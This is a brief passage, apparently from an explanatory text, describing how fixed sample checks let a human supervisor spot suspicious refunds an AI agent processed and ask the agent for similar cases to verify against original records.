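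Fixed checks can also give the supervisor something to ask about. If the morning's sample contains two refunds to accounts opened an hour before the purchase, the supervisor can ask the agent for every other refund like them and check those against the original records too.
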